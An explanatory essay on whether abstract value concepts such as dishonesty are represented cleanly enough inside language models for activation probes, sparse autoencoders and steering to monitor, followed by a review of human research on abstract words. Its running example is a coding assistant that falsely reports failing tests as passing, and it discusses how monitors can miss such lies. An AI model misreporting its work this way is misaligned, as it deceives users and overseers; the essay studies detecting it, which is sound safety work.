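# Are abstract value concepts represented cleanly enough to monitor inside language models?

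## What it means for a concept to be represented cleanly

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, produce text one small piece at a time. A model computes a huge set of numbers before it writes the first word of a reply, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Developers can use this work for safety monitoring, where a detector tracks the numbers while the model runs and flags signs of problems such as dishonesty or harm. They like the idea because the detector might catch a lie that reads exactly like the truth.

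Monitoring a model for dishonesty depends on the model having a consistent internal representation of dishonesty that a detector can find. Such a representation is easier to assume for "bicycle", because bicycles look much alike. A dishonest reply may be a false sentence or a true one that leaves out something important, and the two need not share any surface feature. Dishonesty is a value concept, one of the abstract concepts people use to evaluate conduct, along with honesty, harm, fairness and obligation. If models encode value concepts more weakly than concrete ones, or spread them over more of the model, detectors will miss real cases or flag innocent ones.

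### What makes a concept abstract

Psychologists measure how abstract a word is by asking people to rate it. The most commonly used ratings for English come from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. They paid more than 4,000 people online to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and kept the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of raters knew. The instructions defined a word as concrete if it could be explained by pointing or demonstrating, such as "couch" or "jump", and abstract if it could be explained only with other words, such as "justice".

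A word's concreteness rating is the average of these judgements. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) illustrates the scale with "bicycle", rated 4.89, and "justice", rated 1.45. "Equality" is rated 1.41 and "religion" 1.71. In *concreteness ratings*, an online copy of the data, "untruthfulness" is rated 1.73, "cardboard" 4.9 and "sled" a unanimous 5. *Can you feel meaning?*, a study that drew its word lists from the same norms, reports ratings between 1.25 and 1.90 for "value", "principle" and "ideal".

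Words for morally charged acts can get much higher concreteness ratings. "Abortion" is rated 3.41 in a list of nouns from the norms that the University of Stuttgart publishes. Raters disagreed more about "abortion" than about "abdomen". The standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings spread around the average, is 1.39 for "abortion" and 0.67 for "abdomen". Words for moral subjects are therefore not always abstract, and researchers who compare "moral" with "concrete" vocabulary need to check the rating of each word.

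The scale has oddities that matter when it is used to study models. Brysbaert and colleagues told their raters to consider all the senses and bodily action, but the ratings mostly follow sight and touch. "Deafening" scored 1.41, as abstract as "equality", though people experience deafening noise directly. "Loving" scored 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, though surely more of the raters had loved someone than had sailed. The same paper reports a more basic objection from other psychologists, that "abstract" may group together classes of words that have little in common, such as words for emotions, mental states and mathematics. If they are right, a result about abstract words in general may not hold for value concepts.

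Context also affects concreteness ratings. *CONcreTEXT norms* (Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings for words inside sentences, and notes that "field" means different things in "research field", "magnetic field" and "wheat field". Ratings in context still correlated highly with ratings of the same words alone, so single-word norms remain usable for a first sorting. But a monitor has to work on words in context, and "harm" to a knee is much more concrete than "harm" to a reputation.

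### From activations to a probe

Suppose a company uses a language model as a coding assistant. The assistant runs some tests, three fail, and it tells the user that all of them passed. The company wants to be alerted to replies like this, so it sets out to build a probe for dishonesty.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of processing stages called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model the list is several thousand numbers long. One can think of it as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction is a fixed line in that space. If *x* is the activation and *w* is a list of equal length that gives the direction, the position of *x* along it is

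*w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d*

where *d* is the number of dimensions. The company hopes that for some choice of *w*, dishonest replies have high values of this sum and honest replies low ones.

A probe is a small classifier that finds such a pattern from examples. The company collects replies that it has already sorted into honest and dishonest, records the activations, and fits a formula to them. A linear probe uses a single direction. Its usual form is

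*p = σ(w·x + b)*, with *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the reply is dishonest, *b* is a constant that shifts the dividing point, and *σ* maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b*, without changing the language model, until *p* is near 1 for the dishonest examples and near 0 for the honest ones.

A simpler way to get a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the dishonest ones. It requires no fitting, and it makes it easy to see how a probe goes wrong. Imagine activations of only two numbers, where the first is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 for fiction and 0 for factual text. Suppose the company took all its dishonest examples from novels and all its honest ones from news reports. The averages are then (1, 2) and (0, 0), so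 the direction is (1, 2). A lie in a factual report has activation (1, 0) and scores 1, while fiction with no lie in it has activation (0, 2) and scores 4. If the threshold is 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two training averages, the detector misses the lie and flags the fiction.

Fiction is a confound here, meaning that it accompanies lying in the training examples and a probe may detect it instead. A fitted linear probe can make the same error because fiction predicts the label in those examples just as well as lying does, so only better examples help.

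Both methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

*x ≈ c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m*

Each *v* is a direction, each *f* is a strength that is zero or positive, and *c* is a constant list. The dictionary's entries are called features. There may be tens of thousands of them or many more, but training penalises using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The company might search the dictionary for a feature that fits the name "dishonesty", but the training does not guarantee that it will find one.

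Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, whereas a probe alone shows only a correlation. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, replacing *x* with *x + αv*, and sees what the model writes. If the assistant misreports its tests more often when *α* is positive and less often when *α* is negative, then the direction affects its reports. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction disturbs a model's output, so a careful experimenter also tries random directions of the same length.

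### How to score a detector

Every detector in the coding example produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Researchers like the AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold, but it can make a monitor look much better than it is. For example, the scores of honest and dishonest replies might follow bell curves of the same width, with the dishonest curve shifted upwards so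 that the AUROC is 0.95. At the threshold that flags 1% of honest replies, the detector would then catch only half of the dishonest ones.

False positives are a bigger problem when dishonest replies are rare. If the assistant writes a million replies and 100 of them are dishonest, this detector flags 50 of those along with about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly one alarm in 200 is genuine. Someone reviewing the alarms by hand will soon start ignoring them. For a working monitor, recall at a very low false positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC, and readers can't work it out from a paper that reports only AUROC.

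### Four senses of "clean"

People who say that a model represents honesty "cleanly" may mean that the representation is separable, general, selective or stable. A representation can have one of these properties without the others, and each has to be measured separately.

Separability means that a detector can tell activations with the concept from activations without it. The measure is the detector's AUROC or accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind as the training examples. Scores on the training examples themselves can mislead, because in a space of *d* dimensions a flat boundary can divide up to *d* + 1 points in any way, unless the points are specially arranged. With activations of 4,000 numbers and 500 training examples, a linear probe can therefore sort the training set without error even if the labels came from coin tosses. When a concept is weakly encoded in this sense, the difference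 between the average activations with and without it is small compared with the spread around those averages, and the score on fresh examples stays low.

A concept has generality if the same direction represents it in all contexts. Researchers test this by training a probe in one setting and trying it in another. The company might train on false reports about software tests, then check whether the same probe catches false statements about a delivery date. A large drop in performance means that the probe learned something specific to the first setting. Researchers also train a separate probe in each setting and compute the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. But a low cosine is weaker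 evidence against generality than it seems, because quite different directions can separate the same examples equally well, and training may happen to produce different ones for the two probes. Trying a probe in a new setting tests generality more directly.

Testing for generality can also show whether a concept is scattered across several directions. If a model uses one direction for lies about software and another for flattery, no single direction will detect both, even if each kind of dishonesty is perfectly separable. A developer can run several probes side by side, but this only works for the kinds of dishonesty someone thought to collect, and it increases the number of false alarms.

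A direction is selective if it does not respond to other concepts, including those that usually accompany the target. The carelessly trained probe lacked this property. Measuring selectivity requires hard negative examples, which for the dishonesty probe would be honest replies that are fictional, rude, hesitant or about crime. Researchers would then check the false positive rate on each group. They can also train an ordinary text classifier on the words of the same replies. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the experiment gives no reason to think that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

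A concept's representation is stable if the same probe keeps detecting it throughout a conversation and after the model is updated. In a long conversation, a signal may appear at the token where a lie begins and fade a sentence later, so a monitor that samples the wrong token misses it. When the developer retrains the model, a direction that tracked the concept in the old version may track something else in the new one. Researchers can test for both problems by freezing the probe and measuring its recall and false positive rate again, at later tokens and on the updated model. Most experiments use one model at one date, so their results don't show whether a probe still works after an update.

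### Three things a dishonesty signal may mean

If the company's probe does well on all four counts and gives a new reply a high score, the company still has to work out what the probe has detected. The reply may mention dishonesty, as when the assistant explains how the law defines fraud. It may describe a dishonest act, as when the assistant summarises a novel in which a dealer sells a car with failing brakes and claims it is sound. Or the reply may itself be dishonest, as when the assistant writes "All tests pass" but takes that to be false.

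An assistant that explains fraud law or summarises the novel may be entirely honest. The lie about the tests contains no word related to dishonesty, and the same sentence would be a truthful report if the tests had passed. It is a lie because it contradicts what the model picked up from the test log. If the model had misread the log and taken the tests to have passed, the sentence would still be false, but the model would only have made a mistake. A researcher who labels replies as true or false is therefore labelling something other than honesty.

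David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a general account of this gap. It distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the tests passed. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, intending it, giving it a probability, or supposing it for the sake of argument. A model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so knowing the concepts isn't enough to identify the proposition. Knowing the proposition isn't enough to identify the attitude either. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war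 as its goal.

In the coding assistant's case, the lie requires at least that the model takes the tests to have failed and asserts that they passed. Many people would add that it must intend the user to believe the assertion. These are all distinct from the concept of dishonesty, so the assistant could in principle misreport the tests without any activations related to dishonesty as a topic. A probe that had learned to detect the topic would then miss the lie.

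Chalmers thinks we can mostly set aside the question of whether a model must have a mind to "take" something to be false. He proposes to speak of a system's models of the world, its goals and its probabilities in a sense broad enough to cover a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. Experimenters can use an equally modest sense of "takes to be false". If a model reliably answers that three tests failed when asked neutrally, and then tells the user that none did, they have reasonable grounds to say that it asserted what it took to be false.

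Chalmers's distinction between active and dormant attitudes implies a further limit on monitors. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is dormant. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's active attitudes are in its activations and its dormant ones are in its weights, the numbers set by training. A monitor that reads activations can at best detect attitudes that are active at that moment. If the assistant would misreport its tests only under deadline pressure, its activations may show no sign of this when there is no deadline.

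A monitor may not need to decode propositions, just as a smoke alarm doesn't need to identify what is on fire. Perhaps some recognisable internal state accompanies a model's lies whatever they are about. A linear probe could then find that state before the rest of Chalmers's programme is complete, and nothing in his argument excludes this. Testing whether such a state exists requires experiments that keep the three meanings apart. The cleanest design holds the reply fixed and changes what the model has seen. For example, the model replies "All tests pass" after a log with no failures and after a log with three. A detector of vocabulary or subject matter in the reply gives both the same score. But a probe could respond to the word "failed" in one of the logs, so the design also needs cases in which the model sees the failures and reports them truthfully.

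A monitor usually needs to detect the model's own lies, because its purpose is to catch misconduct by the model. People routinely ask assistants about fraud, edit crime novels with them and have them summarise court cases, while lies by the assistant itself may be rare. A monitor that responds to the topic of deception will therefore raise most of its alarms on innocent replies, for the arithmetic reasons given above, and it may miss a plain false report by the model.

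Sometimes the model's own sincerity hardly matters. A company that wants to stop customers from using its assistant to write scam letters needs to detect a dishonest act in the text. The same distinctions apply to the other value concepts. A reply can mention harm, describe someone being harmed, or be a way for the model to help cause harm. A text can discuss obligations or report that someone has one, but neither shows that the model is treating a rule as binding on what it does next.

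## How people learn and represent abstract words

Psychologists have long studied whether people have a weaker grasp of abstract concepts than of concrete ones. They have looked at when children learn each kind of word, how quickly adults recognise them, which words patients lose after brain damage, and what happens in the brain when someone reads "justice" rather than "bicycle". Most of this work treats abstract words as one group. Value words such as "honesty" and "harm" are a small part of that group and not always typical of it.

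### When children learn abstract words

Children learn abstract words later than concrete ones, but the measured delay depends on whether researchers ask parents which words their toddlers say or ask adults to estimate when they learned a word themselves. Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller (2026) used both methods in *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?*, taking concrete words from the top quarter of concreteness ratings and abstract words from the bottom quarter. For toddlers, they used a standard parent checklist and counted a word as learned once more than half the children said it. Concrete words reached that mark at 20.2 months on average and abstract words at 26.4 months. For later years, they used adults' estimates for 5,927 concrete and 5,812 abstract words, which averaged 8.6 and 11.3 years. By both methods, the average age was roughly 30% higher for abstract words.

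The toddler figure is unreliable. The checklist contains no abstract nouns and only 11 abstract verbs and adjectives, such as "pretend" and "good". Dobler and colleagues compared these with the 16 earliest of 382 concrete words, and the earliest few words in a large group will tend to be learned before the average word in a small one, even if the groups don't differ. The adult estimates cover far more words, but adults remember little of their infancy. Their estimates put only "mama" and "momma" before the age of two, whereas parents report that a typical two-year-old says about 300 words.

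The gap of 2.7 years in the adult estimates is about one standard deviation. If the estimates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen abstract word is learned later than a randomly chosen concrete word almost four times out of five. That difference is large by the standards of psychology, but children still learn many abstract words early.

Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2017), in *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, used the same kind of estimates for 13,266 words to track how children's vocabulary changes with age. They counted words with a concreteness rating below 3 as abstract. Such words make up less than 10% of the words children know before age four and more than 40% by age 12, with the steepest rise at about eight and a half. Words that adults thought they had learned early were also more frequent in the subtitles of British children's television,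 which gives the estimates some support, although Ponari and colleagues acknowledge that hearing a word is not the same as understanding it.

The delay begins before children can talk. Bergelson and Swingley (2013), in *The acquisition of abstract words by young infants*, showed pairs of videos side by side to 98 infants aged 6 to 16 months while a parent named one of the two events. On average, the infants looked at the named video from 10 months, and did so much more strongly from about 14 months. Six-month-olds can already do this for concrete words such as "apple". The abstract words in the experiment included "eat" and "all gone", which are much less abstract than "justice". Most people would call "eat" concrete, because anyone can demonstrate eating.

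Infants probably learn "eat" later than concrete words because they often hear it when nobody is eating, so looking around gives them little help. This problem is greater for "justice". Bergelson and Swingley analysed videos of mothers with their infants and found that the mothers used words like "eat" less often while the event was in view than they used concrete words while the object was in view. In a companion paper, *Social and Environmental Contributors to Infant Word Learning* (2013), the same researchers found that differences in word frequency did not seem to explain the delay, and that infants get better at following a pointing finger at around ten months, about when they start to understand words that are not nouns.

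Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues (2022), in *Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*, filmed eight American children playing with their mothers every two weeks from 12 to 24 months. The children gradually began to use words for things outside the here and now, with jumps between 12 and 15 months and again between 22 and 24 months. Eight children are too few to establish the typical ages of these jumps, but the frequent filming shows that these children did not start using abstract words all at once.

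### Learning from sentences

Some words are very hard to learn by watching. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of "fair", which every child with a sibling soon learns although nobody can point at fairness. The paper describes a series of experiments that put adults in a baby's position to find out how much a learner can work out by watching.

The experimenters recorded about 30 hours of mothers talking to children aged 18 to 24 months and picked out the 24 most common nouns and 24 most common verbs. Adults then watched six silent clips for each word, with a beep wherever the mother had said it, and tried to guess the word. They identified 45% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. A word's concreteness predicted their success better than whether it was a noun or a verb, and nobody guessed "think" or "know".

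Other adults got written clues to the verbs. Some saw only the nouns from the mother's sentences, in alphabetical order, and did about as well as people who watched the clips. Seeing both the nouns and the clips raised the score to about 30%. Another group saw the sentences with nonsense words in place of the content words, which left little except the grammar, as in "Can ver GORP litch on the fulgar?" This group did better than people who had both the nouns and the clips. With all three sources, people identified nearly 80% of the verbs.

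Different clues helped people identify different words. Clips were by far the best clue to "go" but useless for "know", which people almost always identified from the grammar alone. They could not identify "go" that way. Grammar helps with verbs of thinking because a whole clause can follow them, as in "I know you're hiding". Gleitman and colleagues conclude that children first learn some concrete words by matching them to scenes, then use those words to work out some grammar, and then use the grammar to learn words that no scene reveals. They call this syntactic bootstrapping.

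Other developmental psychologists think the delay comes from the concepts. On this view, children don't say "know" until about the fourth year because they don't yet have a working idea of knowledge. The experiments with adults suggest this isn't the complete explanation, since the adults had the concept of knowing and still failed when they had only scenes to go on. A lack of information is therefore enough to produce the delay. But toddlers may lack both the information and the concept, and no experiment on undergraduates can rule that out. The experiments also don't show that children use the grammatical clues that help adults so much.

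It is also unclear how much grammar helps children learn abstract words. Ponari and colleagues point out that a child might just track which words tend to occur together, without analyzing sentence structure. In the adult experiments, the nouns alone were a much weaker clue than the grammar. However, six short lists of nouns are a poor substitute for the millions of sentences from which a child could pick up such patterns.

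Children learn about concrete things from language too. Northwestern University's *By 15 months infants begin to learn new words for objects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 15-month-olds could identify an object after learning about it from language while it was hidden. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement by nine researchers, describes studies of people blind from birth, who know that red is closer to orange than to green. In one small study, 12 such people judged colours much as sighted people do on many emotional scales, though they varied a good deal among themselves. Colour is an abstract concept for them, and they learned a fair amount of its structure from what other people say.

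### Four accounts of the difference

Researchers agree that adults usually recognise and remember concrete words more easily than abstract ones, but disagree about why. *Semantic Neighborhood Effects for Abstract versus Concrete Words* (Danguecan and Buchanan, 2016) lists six theories and their predictions, some of which contradict each other. Two older accounts explain the advantage of concrete words, and two newer ones are attempts to describe what abstract words have instead.

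Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory holds that people store a concrete word such as "bicycle" both verbally and as images or other sensory traces, but store an abstract word such as "justice" only verbally. The theory therefore predicts that people will process concrete words faster, and they usually do. However, Banks and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blind from birth, like sighted people, recognised words for purely visual things faster than abstract words. This result is a difficulty for the theory because visual memories can't explain the difference in people blind from birth.

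The context availability theory, which Paula Schwanenflugel and her colleagues developed in the 1980s, attributes the whole difference between concrete and abstract words to verbal knowledge. It holds that concrete words have strong links to a few contexts, while abstract words have weak links to many. Someone who sees "basis" on its own therefore can't easily think of a situation for it. The theory predicts that abstract words will be as easy as concrete ones once the reader has a context. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* (Hoffman, 2015), a review of work on patients and brain imaging, reports that meaningful contexts did eliminate the advantage of concrete words in Schwanenflugel's experiments. She measured availability by asking people to rate how easily they could imagine a context, which did not explain why contexts for abstract words are hard to find.

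A third account holds that people learn abstract words through emotion, as they learn concrete words through the senses. A child links "apple" to a sight and a taste, and "kindness" or "contempt" to a feeling. This account predicts that children will learn emotionally loaded abstract words before neutral ones, and that adults will recognise abstract words faster than concrete ones if everything else that favours concrete words is equal. Ponari and colleagues cite earlier work by Kousta, Vigliocco and others that found this faster recognition when the words were matched for familiarity, age of learning and how easily people can picture them. But Paivio argues that concrete words have an advantage because they are easier to picture, and the matching removes that difference. The result can therefore show that emotion helps abstract words without showing that Paivio was wrong about ordinary words.

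The analysis of 13,266 words supports the first prediction. Adults thought they had learned both pleasant and unpleasant abstract words earlier than neutral ones. The published statistics imply that emotional tone accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the age at which people learn abstract words. The figure is about the same for concrete words, but people learn unpleasant concrete words slightly later than neutral ones. The same statistics show that emotional tone accounts for only about 3% of the variation in concreteness. Abstract words therefore tend to be more emotional than concrete ones, but the tendency is too weak to use as a rule.

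Ponari and colleagues also tested 60 children aged 6 to 11 directly, and analysed results from 51 of them. The children heard real and made-up words and decided which were real. The real words were 24 abstract and 24 concrete words, each set split equally into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral words. Emotional tone made a significant difference only for abstract words and only at ages eight and nine, when children recognised pleasant words better than neutral ones. Unpleasant words had no advantage at any age.

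That is weak support for the emotional account, which predicts the largest effect in the youngest children. The six- and seven-year-olds may have known too few of the words for an effect to appear, as the paper suggests. The advantage of pleasant words may also reflect what adults choose to say to children. In a collection of speech to children, 89 of 162 abstract words were pleasant and only 25 were unpleasant.

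The fourth account, which Anna Borghi and colleagues call "words as social tools", starts from the variety of things an abstract word covers. A child can see that two cups belong together, but she needs other people to tell her that sharing a cake, waiting for a turn and owning up to a mistake may all be "fair". The account predicts that both children and adults will rely on others more for abstract words than for concrete ones. As support, Banks and colleagues cite findings that people in conversation express more uncertainty and ask more questions about abstract sentences, and that people rating words say they need others' help more for abstract ones. Both findings fit the theory, but they would also follow if abstract words were harder for some other reason, since people ask for help with anything difficult. Borghi is one of the paper's nine authors, so its support for the theory is not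 independent.

These accounts are partly compatible. Ponari and colleagues say that children may learn abstract words from both language and emotion, perhaps in different proportions at different ages. Banks and colleagues go further and say that the simple division into concrete and abstract is outdated. They agree that concepts are points in a space with many dimensions, including the senses, emotion, awareness of the body's internal state, language and social life. Emotional concepts draw more on bodily awareness, while concepts of number and space draw more on perception and movement. They also agree that abstract concepts vary more between people and cultures than concrete ones do.

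Among the words people list as members of categories, "silver" and "beret" have concreteness ratings close to those of "lawyer" and "teammate", although the first two belong to physical categories and the others to social ones. Categories that seem abstract, such as sports and art forms, have members with strong links to the senses and to action. This is probably partly because concreteness ratings mostly reflect sight and touch.

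Danguecan and Buchanan note that concreteness ratings cluster around two values, one in each half of the scale, and take this as evidence that concrete and abstract words form two distinct groups. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, prefer a continuum, along which concepts depend to varying degrees on direct experience and on what people learn through language and social contact. The two positions are compatible as descriptions of the ratings, because a quantity can vary continuously and still cluster around two values.

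The dispute over the role of language is harder to settle. Reinboth and Farkaš argue that the meaning of every concept ultimately comes from people's interaction with the world, and they reject the philosopher Guy Dove's proposal that language can become a basis for concepts in its own right. Many psychologists think that abstract concepts depend on language more than concrete ones do, but Banks and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit this view. When people named as many members of a category as they could, links between words and similarity of sensory experience each helped predict the answers, equally well for abstract and concrete categories.

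### How abstract meanings are organised

People seem to organize concrete words in memory by category and abstract words by association. "Dog" is stored close to "wolf", for example, and "theft" close to "punishment". Sebastian Crutch and Elizabeth Warrington proposed this after studying a woman known as AZ, who had severe language difficulties. In a test that Hoffman describes, she saw four written words, heard one of them and pointed to it. Words that were closely related in her memory interfered with each other, which led to mistakes. She made more mistakes with concrete words when all four belonged to one category, but not when they were merely associated. With abstract words, she made more mistakes when the four were associated, but not when they were synonyms.

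Other patients have shown the same pattern, though at least one research group disputes it. Healthy people show a similar pattern when they look for the odd word out in a list. They are faster with concrete words if the other words are similar in meaning, and faster with abstract words if the other words are associated.

Hoffman has a simple explanation for part of this. Using the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, he counted how often the words in Crutch and Warrington's lists occurred within 100 words of each other. Associated abstract words occurred together more often than abstract synonyms, probably because a writer who has used "theory" has no need to add "hypothesis", "idea" and "premise", but may well need "test". Similar concrete words occurred together even more often than associated concrete words. For example, a sentence about a farm's cows is likely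 to mention its sheep. The contrast between similarity and association may therefore come largely from people's experience of which words occur together, rather than from a separate principle of mental organisation.

Abstract words also appear in a wider range of contexts. Hoffman, Lambon Ralph and Rogers measured this by taking all the contexts in which a word appears in a large body of text and computing their average similarity to each other. Their measure, semantic diversity, is higher when the contexts are less alike. "Spinach", which appears mostly in contexts about cooking and eating, scores 0.99. "Life" scores 2.13 because it appears in biology, biography, theatre reviews and reports of prison sentences. Words such as "also" and "which" score highest, at around 2.4, because they can appear anywhere. Semantic diversity correlates strongly with how hard a word is to picture.

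This resolves the puzzle left by Schwanenflugel's ratings. People struggle to find a context for an abstract word because it has so many that its link to any one of them is weak. However, the measure only shows that a word's contexts vary, and its meaning may not vary with them. A person can mean the same thing by "honesty" when discussing marriage and when discussing tax returns.

Danguecan and Buchanan tested a related property: how tightly a word's nearest neighbours cluster around it when words are arranged by which words they occur with. They used 44 abstract and 44 concrete words, half of each set with tightly clustered neighbours and half with loosely clustered ones, and measured how quickly people responded in four tasks. Clustering consistently affected responses to the abstract words, but not always to the concrete ones. People therefore seem to rely more on a word's links to other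 words when they read an abstract word like "bravery" than when they read a concrete one like "basketball".

The examples of an abstract word may also have less in common with one another than those of a concrete word. Dobler and colleagues illustrate this with beauty, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that no single feature unites everything people call a game. A loved one's eye and a sunset both involve something round, the eye and a dance performance both involve a human being, and the dance and the sunset both involve movement. Each pair shares something that the third example lacks. Hammers, by contrast, all have much the same shape and use. Dobler and colleagues point out that people can still usually tell whether something is beautiful about as easily as whether it is a hammer, even though beauty may lack a defining feature.

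### Whether people mean the same thing

If abstract words depend on talk, feeling and a wide range of examples, people with different histories should attach different meanings to them. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, tested this with 90 Chinese nouns and 20 adults. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, the nouns ranged from physical objects through social and emotional concepts to logical ones such as "relationship" and "effect".

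Wang and Bi compared people in two ways. In the first, each participant rated how the words relate to one another. These ratings give each word a profile, and two people agree about "relationship" to the extent that their profiles for it match, even if neither could define it. The second used participants' brain activity in response to each word instead of ratings. In both comparisons, people differed more on more abstract words.

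This is more convincing than a survey of opinions would be because two independent measures agree. But twenty people are a small sample for a study of how people differ. Low agreement can also arise without any difference in meaning. If each person's ratings of abstract words vary from day to day, two people will seem to disagree even if their average ratings are identical.

A study of ordinary writing provides similar evidence from a much larger sample. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* derived word meanings for each of 500 Reddit users from patterns in everything they had written on the site, between 3.8 and 32.3 million words per person. The meanings differed significantly between users, and concreteness and semantic diversity explained part of the difference. Some of the difference may reflect what users write about rather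 than what they mean, because the same word appears alongside different words when the subject changes.

People don't fully agree on concrete words either. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* describes work by Celeste Kidd and her colleagues, who found many differences between people's concepts even for a noun like "penguin". People agree on which bird the word names but differ in what else they associate with it. So individual variation is normal for all concepts, and abstract ones vary more. None of these studies tested words for values as a separate group, so they don't establish how much two people's concepts of "fair" differ.

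### Evidence from brain damage

Patients who lose part of their knowledge of words usually lose more of the abstract ones. The clearest evidence in Hoffman's review comes from semantic dementia, a rare disease that damages the front of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and gradually reduces a person's knowledge of what words and things mean. In a test where 19 patients chose the closest synonym for a word, all of them did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, by 9% to 44%.

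A few patients show the reverse and understand abstract words better than concrete ones. One, known as AB, could define 90% of abstract words but only 50% of concrete ones. He explained "supplication" as making a serious request for help but had no idea what a poster was. Another patient spoke fluently about his anxiety and well-being but could not name what he used to clear snow from his drive. Though few, these cases show that concrete knowledge depends at least partly on something that abstract knowledge doesn't need, most likely stored information about how things look. If abstract words merely had weaker versions of the same representations, damage should always impair them more.

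Researchers have disagreed about how rare this pattern is. Two studies, with 12 and 11 patients, found that people with semantic dementia generally did better on abstract words, while another found that all 11 of its patients did better on concrete words. Hoffman and Lambon Ralph gave the tests from these studies to a single group of seven patients. The patients did much better on concrete words in the test whose abstract and concrete words differed most in how easily people can picture them. They showed no difference on the tests from the other two studies. The choice of test words therefore explains much of the conflict.

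The patients' earlier lives may explain some of the rest. Many of those with the reverse pattern were highly educated professionals, and the man who could discuss his well-being but not his snow shovel was a retired professor of psychology. Decades of using abstract words may have protected their knowledge of them. Hoffman offers this as a possibility because no study has directly compared the brains or backgrounds of the two kinds of patient.

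Damage elsewhere in the brain causes trouble with abstract words for a different reason. People with semantic aphasia, usually after a stroke, still have their knowledge of words but can't select the part they need. One of them might say "nuts" when shown a squirrel. Six such patients all understood abstract words less well than concrete ones. A sentence that set the scene improved their performance, especially with abstract words, while an irrelevant sentence worsened it. In another study of 13 patients, semantic diversity predicted errors better than word frequency or how easily a word can be pictured, but it did not predict errors in semantic dementia.

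Hoffman and colleagues found the same effect in healthy volunteers when they used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt a region at the front left of the brain that helps people choose between meanings. The volunteers took about 150 milliseconds longer to understand abstract words, but no longer to understand concrete ones. The delay disappeared when they read a meaningful sentence before the word.

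People can have trouble with abstract words for two reasons. In semantic dementia, their knowledge deteriorates, and abstract words are lost first, probably because people know less about them to begin with. In semantic aphasia, the knowledge survives but the person can't select the relevant part. A test that presents single words without context will make both problems look like weak representation.

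### What brain scans show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In healthy people, it shows that brain responses to abstract and concrete words differ in degree. Hoffman reports that upper parts of the front of the temporal lobe, which receive strong input from hearing, respond more to abstract words. Lower, inner parts with strong links to vision respond more to concrete words. An area between them responds strongly to both and is among the areas that semantic dementia damages most.

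Abstract words may also involve more of the brain. Danguecan and Buchanan cite an experiment in which people decided whether each word named a food or drink, and abstract words produced more widespread brain activity than concrete ones. The experimenters took this to mean that abstract words have richer meanings, contrary to the usual view. But greater effort would also produce more widespread activity. Hoffman found that one central area was more active for abstract words and attributed this to their being harder to process, so the extent of activity is a poor guide to how much a person knows about a word.

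Abstract words produce brain patterns regular enough for a computer to recognise. Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, scanned speakers of English and Mandarin and trained a classifier that could identify which abstract concept a person had in mind across the two languages. Four dimensions appeared in both groups: how far a concept depends on words, whether it concerns something inside or outside the person, how social it is, and whether it involves rules. The same concept could weigh more heavily on one dimension in one language than in the other.

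This is compatible with the disagreements that Wang and Bi measured, because a classifier can identify a concept from what people share even if they also differ a great deal. If the main dimensions are the same in languages as different as English and Mandarin, the differences between individuals are variations on a common structure.

None of this requires a sharp line between abstract and concrete words. Hendrikx and Beinborn (2020), in *The Fluidity of Concept Representations in Human Brain Signals*, looked for one in brain scans of 16 people thinking about 69 concrete and 63 abstract concepts. Participants saw each concept in a sentence, with a picture, and in a cloud of related words. A classifier trained on labelled examples could tell the two kinds of concept apart better than chance for more than three quarters of the participants, in each of three brain regions. Accuracy varied widely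 between participants and exceeded 80% for some.

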